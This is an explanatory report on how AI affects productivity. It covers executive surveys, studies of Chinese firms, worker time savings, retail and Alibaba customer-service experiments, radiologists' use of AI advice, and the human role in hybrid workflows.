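Even the companies that gave 51job a verdict were comparing AI with their expectations, which is a poor substitute for measuring its effect. A company that expected nothing and gained 1 percent can say that AI exceeded expectations, while one that expected 50 percent and gained 20 will be disappointed. In the survey, 10.1 percent said the effect clearly exceeded expectations, 24.5 percent that it basically met them, 28.98 percent that it partly met them and 6.62 percent that it fell below them. If "partly met" counts as falling short, about half of the companies with an opinion were disappointed.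 That is close to the 49 percent in the survey of executives by Deloitte China and the University of Hong Kong centre, whereas the 6.62 percent alone is far below it.

What companies measure can bias their view of what AI is for. 杨 cites a survey of almost 130 entrepreneurs in China in which nearly 70 percent saw cutting costs and raising efficiency as AI's greatest value. 杨 notes that cost savings appear sooner and are easier to measure. A company that counts only hours saved will tend to choose projects that save hours, and may pass over one that would have given it a better product.

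Merola and colleagues point to another problem with poor measurement, especially at small and medium-sized companies. Managers who have no indicators of how employees spend their time find it hard to redirect the hours that AI saves. If so, the lack of evaluation is one reason that gains on individual tasks do not improve the company's results.

A gain may be real even if nobody recorded it. The gains that companies record may also not be typical, because short, repetitive tasks with a clear start and end are the easiest to time, and AI tends to do well at them.

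### What a sound measurement needs

The first requirement is a baseline, a record of how the work went before AI. Besides the figure of 6,000 items a day, the insurer would need to know which months the average covers, how many hours the employees worked and how difficult the items were. Without this, it might compare a quiet month before the change with a busy one after it.

What a gain means also depends on what the AI is compared with. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomized experiments at one large online retailer that sells across borders. In the five with detailed data, generative AI's effect on sales ranged from undetectable to a 16.3 percent increase. The largest effect came from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought anything. The comparison group had no live help, so a team of human advisers might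 have raised sales too. For search, where the retailer already used machine learning, the gain was only 2 to 3 percent.

The insurer also needs a comparison group, ideally chosen at random. It could give AI to 150 of its 300 employees first and to the others three months later, so everyone would eventually get the tool.

Comparison groups are becoming harder to keep as people get used to AI, because someone who relies on it has good reason to avoid a trial that may randomly assign them to work without it. METR had this problem when measuring how AI affects experienced software developers. In its first experiment, in 2025, developers took 19 percent longer on tasks with AI. In a later one, returning participants took an estimated 18 percent less time, although the true effect could have been anywhere from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. METR believes the gain may be much larger among the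 developers and tasks missing from the experiment. Some developers report very high gains, but METR's earlier work showed that such estimates can be quite unreliable.

Quality checks should cover both what customers think and whether their problem is solved. At Alibaba, customers gave better ratings on average when employees used the assistant, but just as many came back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant helped employees communicate but gave them no new power to fix problems, because Alibaba's rules on refunds and exchanges stayed the same. Among the fifth of employees who had the best ratings beforehand, access to the assistant lowered ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and slightly more customers came back. An insurer that looked only at average speed would miss these declines. Fang and colleagues made a similar check on sales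 and found that product returns and ratings did not get worse.

The full cost of using AI includes software, data preparation, training, the time employees spend checking results and the work of other departments. Labour productivity leaves most of these out. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* separates growth that comes from giving workers more capital from growth in multifactor productivity, which extra capital and labour do not explain. It suggests that some recent growth in labour productivity may come from the capital companies added when they adopted AI. A company can look more productive per hour in this way while getting no more out of each yuan it spends.

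The cost of AI matters less when the productivity gain is larger. If AI raises a company's output per hour by 3 percent but costs more than 3 percent of its wage bill, the combined cost of labour and software per unit of output rises. At the insurer, where 300 people process 2.5 times as many items, AI could cost as much as these employees' entire pay and the cost per item would still fall by 20 percent. Checking whether the 15,000 items are comparable to the original 6,000 would be more useful there than negotiating the price of the software.

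The measurement also has to last long enough for the effect to settle. Alibaba's employees used the assistant more and more over the four weeks, so its effect may still have been changing when the experiment ended on 19 February 2024. The next day, the company gave the assistant to all its customer service staff, so there was no longer a comparison group.

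## Whether gains appear across whole firms and economies

Most researchers who survey thousands of firms or workers find that AI has raised productivity by a few percent at best. That is far below the insurer's 150 percent or the 20 to 30 percent that some Chinese manufacturers reported.

### What executives report

The broadest evidence comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which draws on surveys of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four surveys, and all four aim to represent firms in general, including those with no AI success to report. Executives ticked the technologies their firm used from a list that included text generation, machine learning for data, robotics and autonomous vehicles. Sixty-nine percent of firms ticked at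 least one and so counted as AI users.

Eighty-nine percent of all the executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years, and more than 90 percent said it had not affected employment. (An earlier version of the paper said "more than 80 percent", which the ILO's May 2026 review repeats.) The average productivity gain was 0.29 percent over the whole three years.

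The executives chose among no effect, a small gain or loss of up to 5 percent, and a large one of more than 5 percent. The researchers counted every small effect as 2.5 percent and every large one as 7.5 percent. If 11 percent of firms accounted for the entire average gain of 0.29 percent, their own gain averaged about 2.6 percent.

This method understates exceptional gains, because it counts a firm that gained 25 percent as having gained 7.5 percent. But such firms would have to be fairly common to change the average much. If one firm in 100 had gained 25 percent, counting its full gain would raise the average from 0.29 percent to about 0.47 percent.

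Executives expect larger productivity gains over the next three years, averaging 1.4 percent. The forecasts range from 0.9 percent in Germany and Australia to 2.3 percent in the United States, but 60 percent of firms expect no effect. Executives also expect AI to raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, so about half of the forecast productivity gain would come from employing fewer workers.

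These executives have a good record of predicting their firms' sales and staff numbers a year ahead. Forecasting the effects of a new technology over three years is harder, and their views are changing. In the United Kingdom, the forecast gain rose from 1.5 to 1.9 percent in less than a year.

Caixin described a survey of nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries that looks like a later round of the same project. Its average of about 0.6 percent over three years is twice the earlier figure, though the mix of countries also changed.

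Survey estimates of productivity gains depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives in the United States in late 2025. They asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated from the answers that it had raised revenue per employee by about 0.6 percent in 2025 alone. At about the same time, American executives in the four-country survey reported a gain less than half as large over three years.

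Baslandze and colleagues also asked executives directly how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025. Those at large firms estimated 2.1 percent, and those at small firms 1.7 percent. Both figures are well above the 0.6 percent implied by their answers on revenue and staff. The researchers suggest that revenue will catch up later, or that it does not yet reflect improvements in quality. The executives may also have overestimated the gain, because they can easily see that staff write reports faster but may not notice that the extra reports weren't needed.

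The firms with larger gains tended to use AI to develop products and reach customers. Using AI to cut labour costs had no robust link with productivity. This fits Ernst's view that the big gains come from changing what a company offers, although firms that develop new products may simply be better run.

### Econometric studies of Chinese firms

None of these surveys covers China, but *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (Zeng, Wang and Sun, 2025) uses company accounts to study more than 3,000 listed Chinese firms from 2016 to 2022. It measures each firm's AI capability by adding three scores: how often management mentioned AI in the annual report, the value of AI-related assets in the accounts, and the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills. A firm that often mentions AI in its annual report can therefore score some points without using it.

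Their main finding is that AI benefits firms only in some technical fields. They rated each field's readiness for AI from 0 to 1, based on how often its patents also fell under an AI category. In the least ready fields, firms with more AI capability had lower productivity the following year. The relationship improved as readiness rose, but mainly when the whole field moved closer to AI. Firms that moved their own patenting towards AI-ready fields saw no clear benefit. The researchers advise companies in unready fields to wait.

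The effect is very small in the basic analysis. Among firms with equal AI capability, labour productivity was 3 percent of a standard deviation higher in the most ready fields than in the least ready. The same fraction of a standard deviation in men's height is about two millimetres.

Zeng and colleagues get effects 10 to 20 times as large from a second method, which uses the number of AI policies in a firm's province to predict its AI capability. They assume that a new local subsidy pushes some firms to invest in AI for reasons unrelated to how well those firms are run. The method works only if the policies affect productivity through AI alone. To check this, they looked at firms with no AI staff or assets and found that the policies did not predict their productivity. But a firm that receives an AI grant may also spend the money on new machinery, and the check would miss this because it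 excludes firms that received grants and invested.

Jian, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The sustainability payoff of AI*, report a more favourable result for Chinese listed firms from 2011 to 2023. They compared changes in productivity between firms with different exposure to AI and found that greater "AI intensity" significantly raised total factor productivity. The comparison assumes that the firms would otherwise have developed in parallel, which is hard to guarantee because fast-growing companies are often the first to invest in new technology.

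Both studies mainly cover the years before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, so their findings apply more to image recognition and forecasting software than to the chatbots and agents in the ILO study. Listed companies are also larger than most and have easier access to money.

Measuring AI use is also a problem outside China. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in firms and found only four that recorded what the firms used AI for. In one survey he cites, 7 percent of American firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, but 17 percent said they used it in any business function. An average effect for "AI users" can therefore combine very different uses, such as fraud detection at a bank and advertising pictures at a bakery.

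In one result from the review, French firms that developed their own AI remained more productive after researchers corrected for the fact that stronger firms are more likely to use AI. For firms that bought AI from others, the advantage disappeared. Most companies buy their AI, so a simple comparison of users and non-users will probably overstate the technology's effect by including strengths that the users already had.

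The opposite bias is also possible. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee in large American companies. They suggest that outside the technology sector, firms with less productive employees may find AI more attractive. If so, a real gain might not show up in a comparison with other firms, because the adopters were less productive to begin with.

### Time savings and the aggregation paradox

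Surveys of workers show how a gain can shrink before it appears in a company's accounts. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports that users of generative AI in the South Korean survey mentioned earlier saved an average of 3.8 percent of their working time. About half saved almost none, while a small group saved more than 20 percent.

The savings were largest, at 11.8 percent, in work with information, such as problem-solving and data analysis. A few tasks took longer with AI, mostly those involving physical coordination or customer complaints. By contrast, customer service staff at the Chinese insurer more than doubled their daily total. The Korean workers often fitted a chatbot into an existing job, whereas the insurer may have rebuilt the whole department or let software handle the easy cases.

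Only 37.4 percent of the Korean workers had used AI in the previous week, and those users saved 3.8 percent of their working time, so the saving across the whole workforce was 1.4 percent. In the United States, according to the ILO review by Merola and colleagues, users saved 5.4 percent of their weekly hours, or about 1.4 percent across all workers. Danish users reported saving about 3 percent, but researchers who checked administrative records found no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours within two years of ChatGPT's launch.

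The Danish result is valuable because it does not depend on anyone's memory, but it measures earnings and hours rather than output. An employer can keep the benefit of faster work without raising pay, and an employee with a 37-hour contract who finishes tasks early still works 37 hours. The records therefore rule out large effects on pay and hours but do not show whether Danish firms produced more.

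AI clearly speeds up many tasks, yet measured output, earnings and employment across the economy have hardly changed. Merola and colleagues call this an "aggregation paradox", a term from another ILO paper. As possible reasons, they mention slow adoption, too little investment in the changes AI requires, and the long delays also seen with earlier technologies.

Much of the saved time goes to activities that output statistics don't record. In Korea, the share of work time that workers spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, about half an hour in a 40-hour week. They also moved time to tasks that AI doesn't affect. A teacher who prepares worksheets faster and spends longer with a struggling pupil may be doing a better job, but the school's measured output stays the same.

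The main evidence that saved time does not become output is the near-zero correlation (0.008) between the two in the Korean survey. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the correlation would also be zero if everyone's output had risen by 5 percent, however much time they saved. Workers also estimated both figures themselves, and errors in such estimates push a correlation towards zero even when the two are connected. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, and many of them explained that they weren't used to AI yet.

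In June 2026 Suh and Oh published another study with a colleague at the Bank of Korea, and again found that saved time did not raise output. Central Banking's *Time saved by AI does not increase output* reports that they now estimate the saving at 3.9 percent of working time, or 1.5 hours a week. Asia Business Daily's *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch* reports that South Korea's economy grew by 3.9 percent between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2025, and could have grown by 4.9 percent if workers had put all the time they saved into production.

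This makes the paradox seem smaller. Even with no time lost to longer breaks, AI would have added only about one percentage point in two and a half years. A change of that size is hard to find in national statistics, which also move with exports, interest rates and the weather. The Bank of Canada's *AI Paradox* describes productivity growth in advanced economies as still subdued, which is consistent with AI having a modest effect hidden by other factors.

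Economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise productivity. In forecasts listed by Yotzov and colleagues, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity in the United States by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani think generative AI could raise labour productivity there by 1.5 percentage points a year, or about 16 percent over the same period. The forecasts use different measures, but that explains little of the gap.

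### Seven experiments at an online retailer

Some company-level gains have been confirmed in randomized experiments. Fang and colleagues report seven such experiments at an online retailer, each covering tens of thousands to millions of shoppers or products, with prices unchanged. The table shows the five uses of generative AI that have detailed sales data.

| Use of generative AI | What the comparison group had | Change in sales |
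|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | An automatic notice that no help was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreting search queries in other languages | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | Human descriptions, or none | +2.1% |
| Personalised marketing messages | Standard messages by staff | +1.6% (could be chance) |
| Rewriting titles of Google advertisements | The sellers' own titles | −4.5% (could be chance) |

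The chatbot filled a gap, because the retailer kept its few human agents for problems after a purchase. The estimate of its effect is fairly rough, since the data fit a gain anywhere from about 5 to 28 percent. It also applies only to shoppers who asked for help.

AI added less or nothing where the company already had a working system. The advertising model had no special training for that job, and the researchers think it may have dropped the keywords that help an advertisement win a place on Google. They estimate that the four uses with positive effects together bring in about $5 more per consumer a year.

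Labour productivity depends on how many people a company needs as well as how much it sells, so higher sales do not always raise it. Suppose a company with 100 employees sells $1 million of goods a month, or $10,000 per employee. AI raises sales by 3 percent, but the company needs four more people to pack the extra orders and maintain the software. Sales per employee then fall to about $9,900, even though the 3 percent gain in sales is real. Fang and colleagues measured what shoppers spent but did not track the labour needed for each sale.

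The reverse can also happen. In a further test, the chatbot did about as well as human agents, so a retailer that replaced agents with it would make the same sales with fewer hours of work. Results were best when the chatbot could pass difficult questions to a person. Shoppers who had this service spent 11.5 percent more than those served only by people, though the evidence for that difference is weaker.

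The effect on the economy also depends on where the extra sales come from. Most of the increase came from more shoppers buying, while the average amount each buyer spent hardly changed. If those shoppers would otherwise have bought the same kettle from a rival, the retailer's gain does not raise the country's output. The rival can also introduce its own chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that competition may cancel part of the gain as adoption widens. But a shopper who finds a better kettle through good advice is better off even if total sales stay the same.

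### Why company cases and surveys differ

Part of the gap comes from differences in scope. The insurer's figure covers one department and the manufacturers' figures may cover single production lines, while the surveyed executives report on their whole firms.

Selection probably explains much of the rest, since only about one executive in nine in the four-country survey reported any effect on productivity. It also affects careful experiments, such as those at the online retailer. Managers there chose the seven uses partly because these looked promising, so the results cannot show what AI would do in the jobs the managers passed over.

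People in trials also tend to use AI more effectively. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points out that researchers often train participants and tell them to use the tools. In ordinary workplaces, people choose whether to use AI and may pick the wrong tool or task. He cites a BCG survey in which only 36 percent of workers felt properly trained.

Most firms still make little use of AI, which would keep the average gain low even if AI works very well in the companies that use it seriously. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Baslandze and colleagues found that the median small firm in the United States planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $258. That is just over a dollar per employee each working day, mostly for subscriptions and services. Spending at this level can easily pay for itself,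 but it is too little to fund a change in how the business runs.

Many firms have only just started using AI, so the timing of the surveys matters. In the United Kingdom, the share of firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 percent during 2025, and a firm that began that autumn would not have had three years to benefit. Some firms may be in the early dip of the J-curve. Zeng and colleagues cite American census data in which firms' productivity fell by 2 percent after they adopted AI. The surveys also came too early to capture most of what companies did with agents in 2026. But if the executives are right, time alone is unlikely to close the gap soon. They forecast a gain of 1.4 percent over three years, less than a tenth of what the Chinese manufacturers say they have already gained.

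Poor measurement could bias the surveys in either direction. An executive whose firm does not measure AI's effects, like most firms in the ILO study, may well answer "no effect" when "I don't know" would be more accurate. Some of the 89 percent probably have small gains that nobody has measured. The American finance executives overstated their gains, if their answers about revenue are more reliable than their answers about output per worker. Better records could reveal gains in some firms and disprove them in others, so poor measurement is more a reason to distrust the exact averages than to expect much larger ones.

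The weakest explanation on present evidence is that AI works better in China. Chinese companies may invest more, as PwC's survey suggests for large ones, and heavier investment could produce larger gains. But the studies of Chinese listed firms do not show gains close to 20 percent, and Zeng and colleagues' careful basic estimate is tiny.

Differences between countries in surveys like these can also reflect how executives answer. Australian executives reported the largest gain so far, at 0.49 percent, but they and the Germans gave the lowest forecast. Americans reported about half that gain and gave the highest forecast. If Chinese executives answered the same questions and reported a gain of 2 percent, researchers should check their companies' accounts before crediting the difference to AI.

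## Hybrid workflows and the part people keep

Most companies that use AI have hybrid workflows, in which AI does part of a job and people still do some of the tasks, check results or make decisions. Under full automation, people look at an individual case only if someone complains afterwards.

### One complaint, handled in different ways

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid. She was travelling when the parcel came, and the return period ended two days ago.

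In an advice workflow, an employee answers the customer. AI reads her message and the order, and suggests a reply that refuses the refund and offers a spare lid. The employee can send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it. He notices that the parcel spent a week at a collection point, so he asks his manager for an exception.

In a relay, AI and the employee handle successive stages of a task. When a customer wants a refund for a kettle, for example, AI collects the order number and a photo of the lid, checks the dates and passes the file to the employee, who takes over the conversation and decides about the refund. He spends no time collecting details, but if AI recorded the wrong kettle, he starts with wrong information.

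Under supervision, AI runs the whole conversation and can offer the spare lid by itself. The employee is responsible for the chat but has several others open. When the customer writes that she is explaining the problem for the third time, monitoring software alerts him and he takes over, but she is already annoyed.

With full automation, the AI refuses the refund and closes the chat. That would be enough for a customer with a simple request, but nobody at the shop would learn about the collection point.

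| Arrangement | Who talks to the customer | Who decides | Which cases a person handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A person | A person | All |
| Relay | AI, then a person | A person | All that reach the later stage |
| Supervision | AI, unless a person takes over | AI, unless a person takes over | Those that a person takes over |
| Full automation | AI | AI | None, except after a complaint |

The same division of work occurs outside customer service. At Mount Tai in Shandong, where steep slopes make power lines dangerous to inspect, the local power company uses AI to search drone photographs for 12 types of defect, Xinhua reported. The software looks for faults, and the company does the rest of the work. The company found and dealt with 31 hazards in the scenic area this year.

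In the Zhaopin and Peking University research, 60.9 percent of Chinese professionals wanted people to lead decisions and processes while AI helps carry them out, according to Xinhua. This preference is not evidence that the arrangement works best, since few people would choose the assisting role for themselves. Xinhua also cited another report presented at the same forum, which found that 62 percent of companies had handed routine tasks to AI in at least some departments and 55 percent had begun to let frontline employees make decisions on their own.

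### What Ernst means by complementarity

None of the press reports on the ILO brief says that the productivity gains came mainly through hybrid workflows. The closest statement is from Kang Yan, chief executive of the recruitment platform Zhaopin, who attributed AI's efficiency gains to collaboration between people and machines. Kang was talking about Zhaopin's own research, and Zhaopin benefits commercially when companies still need people.

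Ernst instead told 陈 that "the key is complementarity." In his view, workers whose jobs complement AI will stay employed, move up to better work and become more productive, while the others risk losing their jobs or having to accept much worse conditions.

AI complements a worker if an hour of their work adds more to output with AI than without it. Suppose an hour of a sales adviser's time brings in 100 yuan without AI. If AI first finds the customers who are interested, the same hour may bring in 180 yuan, so AI complements the adviser. If AI instead answers most customers by itself, the hour may add only 20 yuan. Both workflows are hybrid, but in the second AI has replaced most of what the adviser contributed.

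Ernst's statement therefore does not imply that keeping people in a process makes it more productive, nor does it identify which jobs complement AI. Ernst also promises workers more than complementarity can guarantee, because a company with a fixed number of customers may need fewer advisers once each adviser sells more.

Even if most gains came through hybrid workflows, that might only be because these workflows are so common. Suppose 95 of 100 AI projects are hybrid and each saves 1 million yuan, while the other 5 are fully automated and each saves 10 million. Hybrid projects would then account for about two thirds of the total savings, even though each automated project saves ten times as much.

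### AI as an adviser: Alibaba's assistant

In early 2024, Alibaba tested an assistant that gave advice during customer chats. It improved customers' ratings but did not solve more of their problems. The experiment covered about 2.56 million chats, enough to detect very small effects. Access to the assistant raised the average rating by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and Ni and colleagues estimate that using it in every chat would raise the rating by 0.18 points. The share of rated chats with one or two stars fell by 1.2 percentage points, from about 35 percent.

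The conversations changed more than their outcomes, and customers were no more likely to get a refund. Employees who used the assistant sent more messages for each one the customer sent. Customers wrote shorter messages, uploaded fewer pictures and more often just confirmed what the employee had said.

Ni and colleagues then divided the employees into fifths by their earlier ratings. With access to the assistant, average ratings rose by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth, 0.19 in the second and 0.08 in the third. They did not clearly change in the fourth, and fell by 0.28 in the highest. All these employees had been in the job for less than a year, about four months on average, so even the top performers were beginners. The result may not apply to people with ten years' experience.

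The gain in the lowest fifth looks suspiciously large. If the fourth group's effect was zero, the five effects average 0.16 points, almost four times the overall effect. The groups may have unequal weight in the overall figure, for example because some employees receive fewer ratings. Regression to the mean could also explain the gap. An employee who gets several angry customers one month will usually have better ratings the next, with or without AI, and one who has a lucky month will usually have worse ones. Comparing employees with and without the assistant within the same fifth removes this problem, and Ni and colleagues describe their comparison that way. But the pattern is just what regression to the mean would produce, so it would be useful to repeat the analysis with groups based on older ratings.

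The researchers suggest that the best-rated fifth of employees did worse with the assistant because it disrupted a routine that already worked. Employees handled an average of 2.7 chats at once. When the best-rated fifth used the assistant, they spent longer away from a chat before returning to it and replied more slowly in its later stages. More of their customers came back within ten minutes. In half of these absences, the employees went to the opening stage of another chat, where the assistant offers its suggestions. A ready-made diagnosis may have tempted them to start on the next customer before finishing with the last. Some of these estimates are imprecise, and the researchers say their data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

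There was little evidence for the alternative explanation that the best employees trusted bad suggestions. They used the assistant in about 18 percent of chats, compared with 39 percent for the lowest fifth, and rated it more sceptically in a survey.

Employees did not filter AI's suggestions very well. The researchers compared the problem AI identified with the one the employee recorded at the end of the chat. In the lowest fifth, employees used 40.4 percent of the suggestions where the two matched and 37.0 percent of those where they didn't. In the highest fifth, they used 19.7 and 15.5 percent. A suggestion can be useful even if it names the wrong category, and employees could edit it before sending. But if their main contribution was to catch AI's mistakes, they should have rejected far more of the mismatched suggestions.

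### AI as an adviser: radiology

The same difficulty appears in medical imaging, where mistakes are more serious. In a 2023 experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists AI predictions to combine with their own reading of the images. On average, the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a paper on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, reports the radiology researchers' finding that radiologists gave too little weight to the AI prediction and overlooked how much it drew on the same information as their own judgment.

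A radiologist who doesn't account for the overlap in evidence will be too confident whenever AI agrees. Suppose a disease is equally likely to be present or absent before a scan, and the radiologist and AI each estimate a 60 percent chance after it. If they relied on separate evidence, the combined chance would be about 69 percent (odds of 1.5 multiplied by 1.5, or 2.25 to 1). If both relied on the same shadow, AI has added nothing and the chance is still 60 percent.

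*Learning from an Unknown DGP* re-analysed the radiologists' data and ran a new experiment. In both, people held on to their first assessment even though AI was often more accurate.

Other radiologists have followed AI suggestions that were wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of the other cases correctly, but 19.8 percent of those with a wrong suggestion. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

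Suppose an AI system is right about 95 of 100 mammograms, and very experienced readers respond to it as they did in that experiment. They would correct about two of its five mistakes but add about 17 of their own, so about 80 cases would end up right, compared with 95 without them. This is only an illustration, since readers might trust a more accurate tool than the one in the experiment more often. But it shows that human checking adds errors as well as correcting them, and that it adds more as the AI becomes more accurate.

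A radiologist who can't tell good advice from bad can make both kinds of error, ignoring good advice in one case and following bad advice in another. The problem may not be specific to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy regardless of the label.

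More recent evidence comes from hospitals rather than experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used AI that looks for pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). They accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones. Later scans tended to support the radiologists more often when they diagnosed a clot that AI had missed than when they dismissed one it had reported. So they seem to have contributed more by finding clots AI missed than by rejecting its positive results.

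Their disagreements with the system fell sharply at first and then levelled off. They may have learned when to trust it or stopped checking so carefully. The researchers consider the pattern consistent with either explanation.

### A relay in telemarketing

The best-known experiment on a relay, which Merola and colleagues cite as Jia and colleagues (2024), took place at a large call centre that sold credit cards. According to Temple University's *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2025), a summary for managers, the researchers randomly assigned 3,144 prospective customers to groups. In one group, an AI chatbot handled the scripted opening of the call to find people who might be interested, and a human agent then took over and tried to persuade them.

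Temple University reports that agents who worked with AI answered 2.33 times as many questions outside the script, and the share of customers who took a card almost doubled. In later interviews, skilled agents said they enjoyed the more demanding conversations and used them to develop new sales scripts, while beginners felt overwhelmed.

This is complementarity in Ernst's sense, at least for the skilled agents, because AI made an hour of their time worth more. At Alibaba, however, the lowest-rated employees benefited most. The difference probably depends on which part of the work AI does. Alibaba's assistant suggested what to say, which most helps employees who don't already know. The call centre's chatbot took over the easy part of each call, which, as Merola and colleagues point out, left the agents with a larger share of difficult cases.

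The experiment had only 40 agents. If half were skilled, a few unusual people in either group of 20 could change the comparison between skilled agents and beginners. The average gain is more reliable, but the researchers compared the relay with calls that people handled alone, so the result does not show how many cards a chatbot would have sold by itself.

### AI under supervision: Alibaba's agent

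By August 2024, Alibaba was testing an AI agent that could run a whole customer service chat. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. For the first two weeks of August, everyone worked without the agent. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers had it, and the other 345 continued without it.

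The agent handled only standard problems, which made up 5.8 percent of chats. Workers with the agent supervised it in these chats and handled all the others themselves. Monitoring software alerted them when a chat was likely to fail, and they could also step in whenever they wanted. Workers without the agent handled both kinds of chat alone.

On the standard problems, chats became about 15 percent shorter, but ratings dropped by 0.41 points. (The paper's figure of 16.8 percent is based on treating changes in logarithms as percentages, which overstates large reductions. With the same correction, the 32.3 percent reduction in Alibaba's earlier experiment becomes about 28 percent.) The main analysis found no clear change in how many customers contacted Alibaba again about the same problem within seven days. An alternative analysis, which grouped chats by hour instead of by day, found an increase,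 so the agent may have left some problems unsolved.

Across all chats, the average duration fell by 3 percent and ratings did not clearly change.

Wang and colleagues then looked at 11,069 chats that the agent had started, and compared each with a similar chat that a person had handled alone. The table shows the results, with durations converted from logarithms.

| How the chat went | Share of chats | Duration | Rating | Customers who came back |
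|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.86 | No clear change |
| Software alerted the worker to a problem beyond the AI | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software alerted the worker to a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | −0.93 | +6 percentage points |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 percentage points (could be chance) |

Workers took over from the AI agent in 65 percent of the chats, even though Alibaba had selected these problems as suitable for AI. In the largest group, where the agent could not solve the problem, workers brought the result up to the standard of an ordinary human chat, but this took some extra time.

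Workers were much less successful with frustrated customers. The alerts usually came late in the chat, after several useless exchanges. Workers then sent about 9 messages instead of 10, replied more slowly, and did less to look for information or propose solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers held back their effort because they saw little chance of rescuing these conversations. Those who stepped in before any alert tended to do so earlier in the chat, and the damage was smaller.

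These comparisons were not randomized, because the type of chat became clear only after the AI had started. The researchers matched chats with frustrated customers to human chats with similar characteristics, but the customers in the human chats may never have been frustrated. Part of the 0.93-point drop may therefore reflect how hard the customers were to please, rather than what the agent or its supervisor did.

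Failed rescues also explain only a small part of the overall drop in ratings. If each row's change is weighted by its share of chats, about two thirds of the drop comes from chats that AI finished alone. Customers came back no more often after these chats than after human ones, so the AI agent seems to have solved their problems about as well as people did. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked how the AI communicated.

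Introducing the agent also improved the chats that people still handled from start to finish. These became almost 2 percent shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. Workers switched away from them less often, presumably because the agent had taken over some of the routine conversations. The effect per chat is small, but these were 94 percent of all chats, and by a rough calculation they account for about two thirds of the total reduction in chat time.

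(Pay may have contributed. The paper mentions a quality bonus for the chats that workers handled themselves but not for standard problems, so they had a reason to give their own chats more attention.)

Wang and colleagues discuss whether companies should have specialists who only supervise AI, or have the same people supervise it and serve customers. Specialists might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend their days with annoyed customers and could lose touch with ordinary work. People who do both give more attention to their own chats, but may step in too late. The researchers conclude that neither arrangement is best in every respect, but they did not test this, since all the workers with the agent did both jobs.

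### Do people cause the gain?

Both Alibaba experiments compared people who had AI with people who did not, which shows the effect of giving people AI. To measure what people contribute when they work with AI, researchers also need a group of cases that AI handles alone.

Suppose people alone solve 60 of 100 complaints, and people with AI solve 70. Involving people adds 20 solved complaints if AI alone would solve 50, but lowers the total by 5 if AI alone would solve 75. An experiment without an AI-only group couldn't distinguish between these cases, because its results would be 60 and 70 in both.

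The best evidence that people add something comes from the online retailer's chatbot, which only matched human agents' sales on its own but seems to have outsold them when it could pass difficult questions to a person. At Alibaba, workers finished thousands of chats that the AI agent couldn't, and those customers would otherwise have had no solution.

The radiology experiments suggest the opposite. In them, a person and an AI judge the same image, and the person has to guess which of them is right. Human involvement seems more valuable when people can do something the AI can't, such as authorise an exception, than when they repeat its work as a check. If so, which cases a company sends to people matters more than how many people it keeps.

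People may also stay involved because someone has to be responsible for the result. Kang said that AI can take on more of the execution, but that key judgments and final responsibility must always rest with people. Many companies have not settled the related question of who owns the intellectual property that AI produces. In the Zhaopin and Peking University report, 51.3 percent had vague rules on this or none.

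Customers value having a person who can be held responsible, even if that person doesn't raise output. Someone who has been refused a refund, for example, may want to argue with a human being. But responsibility is only useful if the person can act on it. If a supervisor has four chats open and gets an alert after the customer has lost patience, he is responsible for a failure he had little chance to prevent.

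Chinese employers also have a legal reason to keep people. Courts in Beijing and Hangzhou have ruled that companies must retrain or reassign workers before dismissing them, according to Bloomberg's *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Tells Firms to Pair AI Adoption With Support for Affected Workers* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidance asking employers to give notice and help with job changes before they introduce AI on a large scale. A company that reassigns its former clerks to check AI's work may be doing so to follow these rules rather than to improve its results, and from outside its workflow would look the same as one in which the checks are essential.

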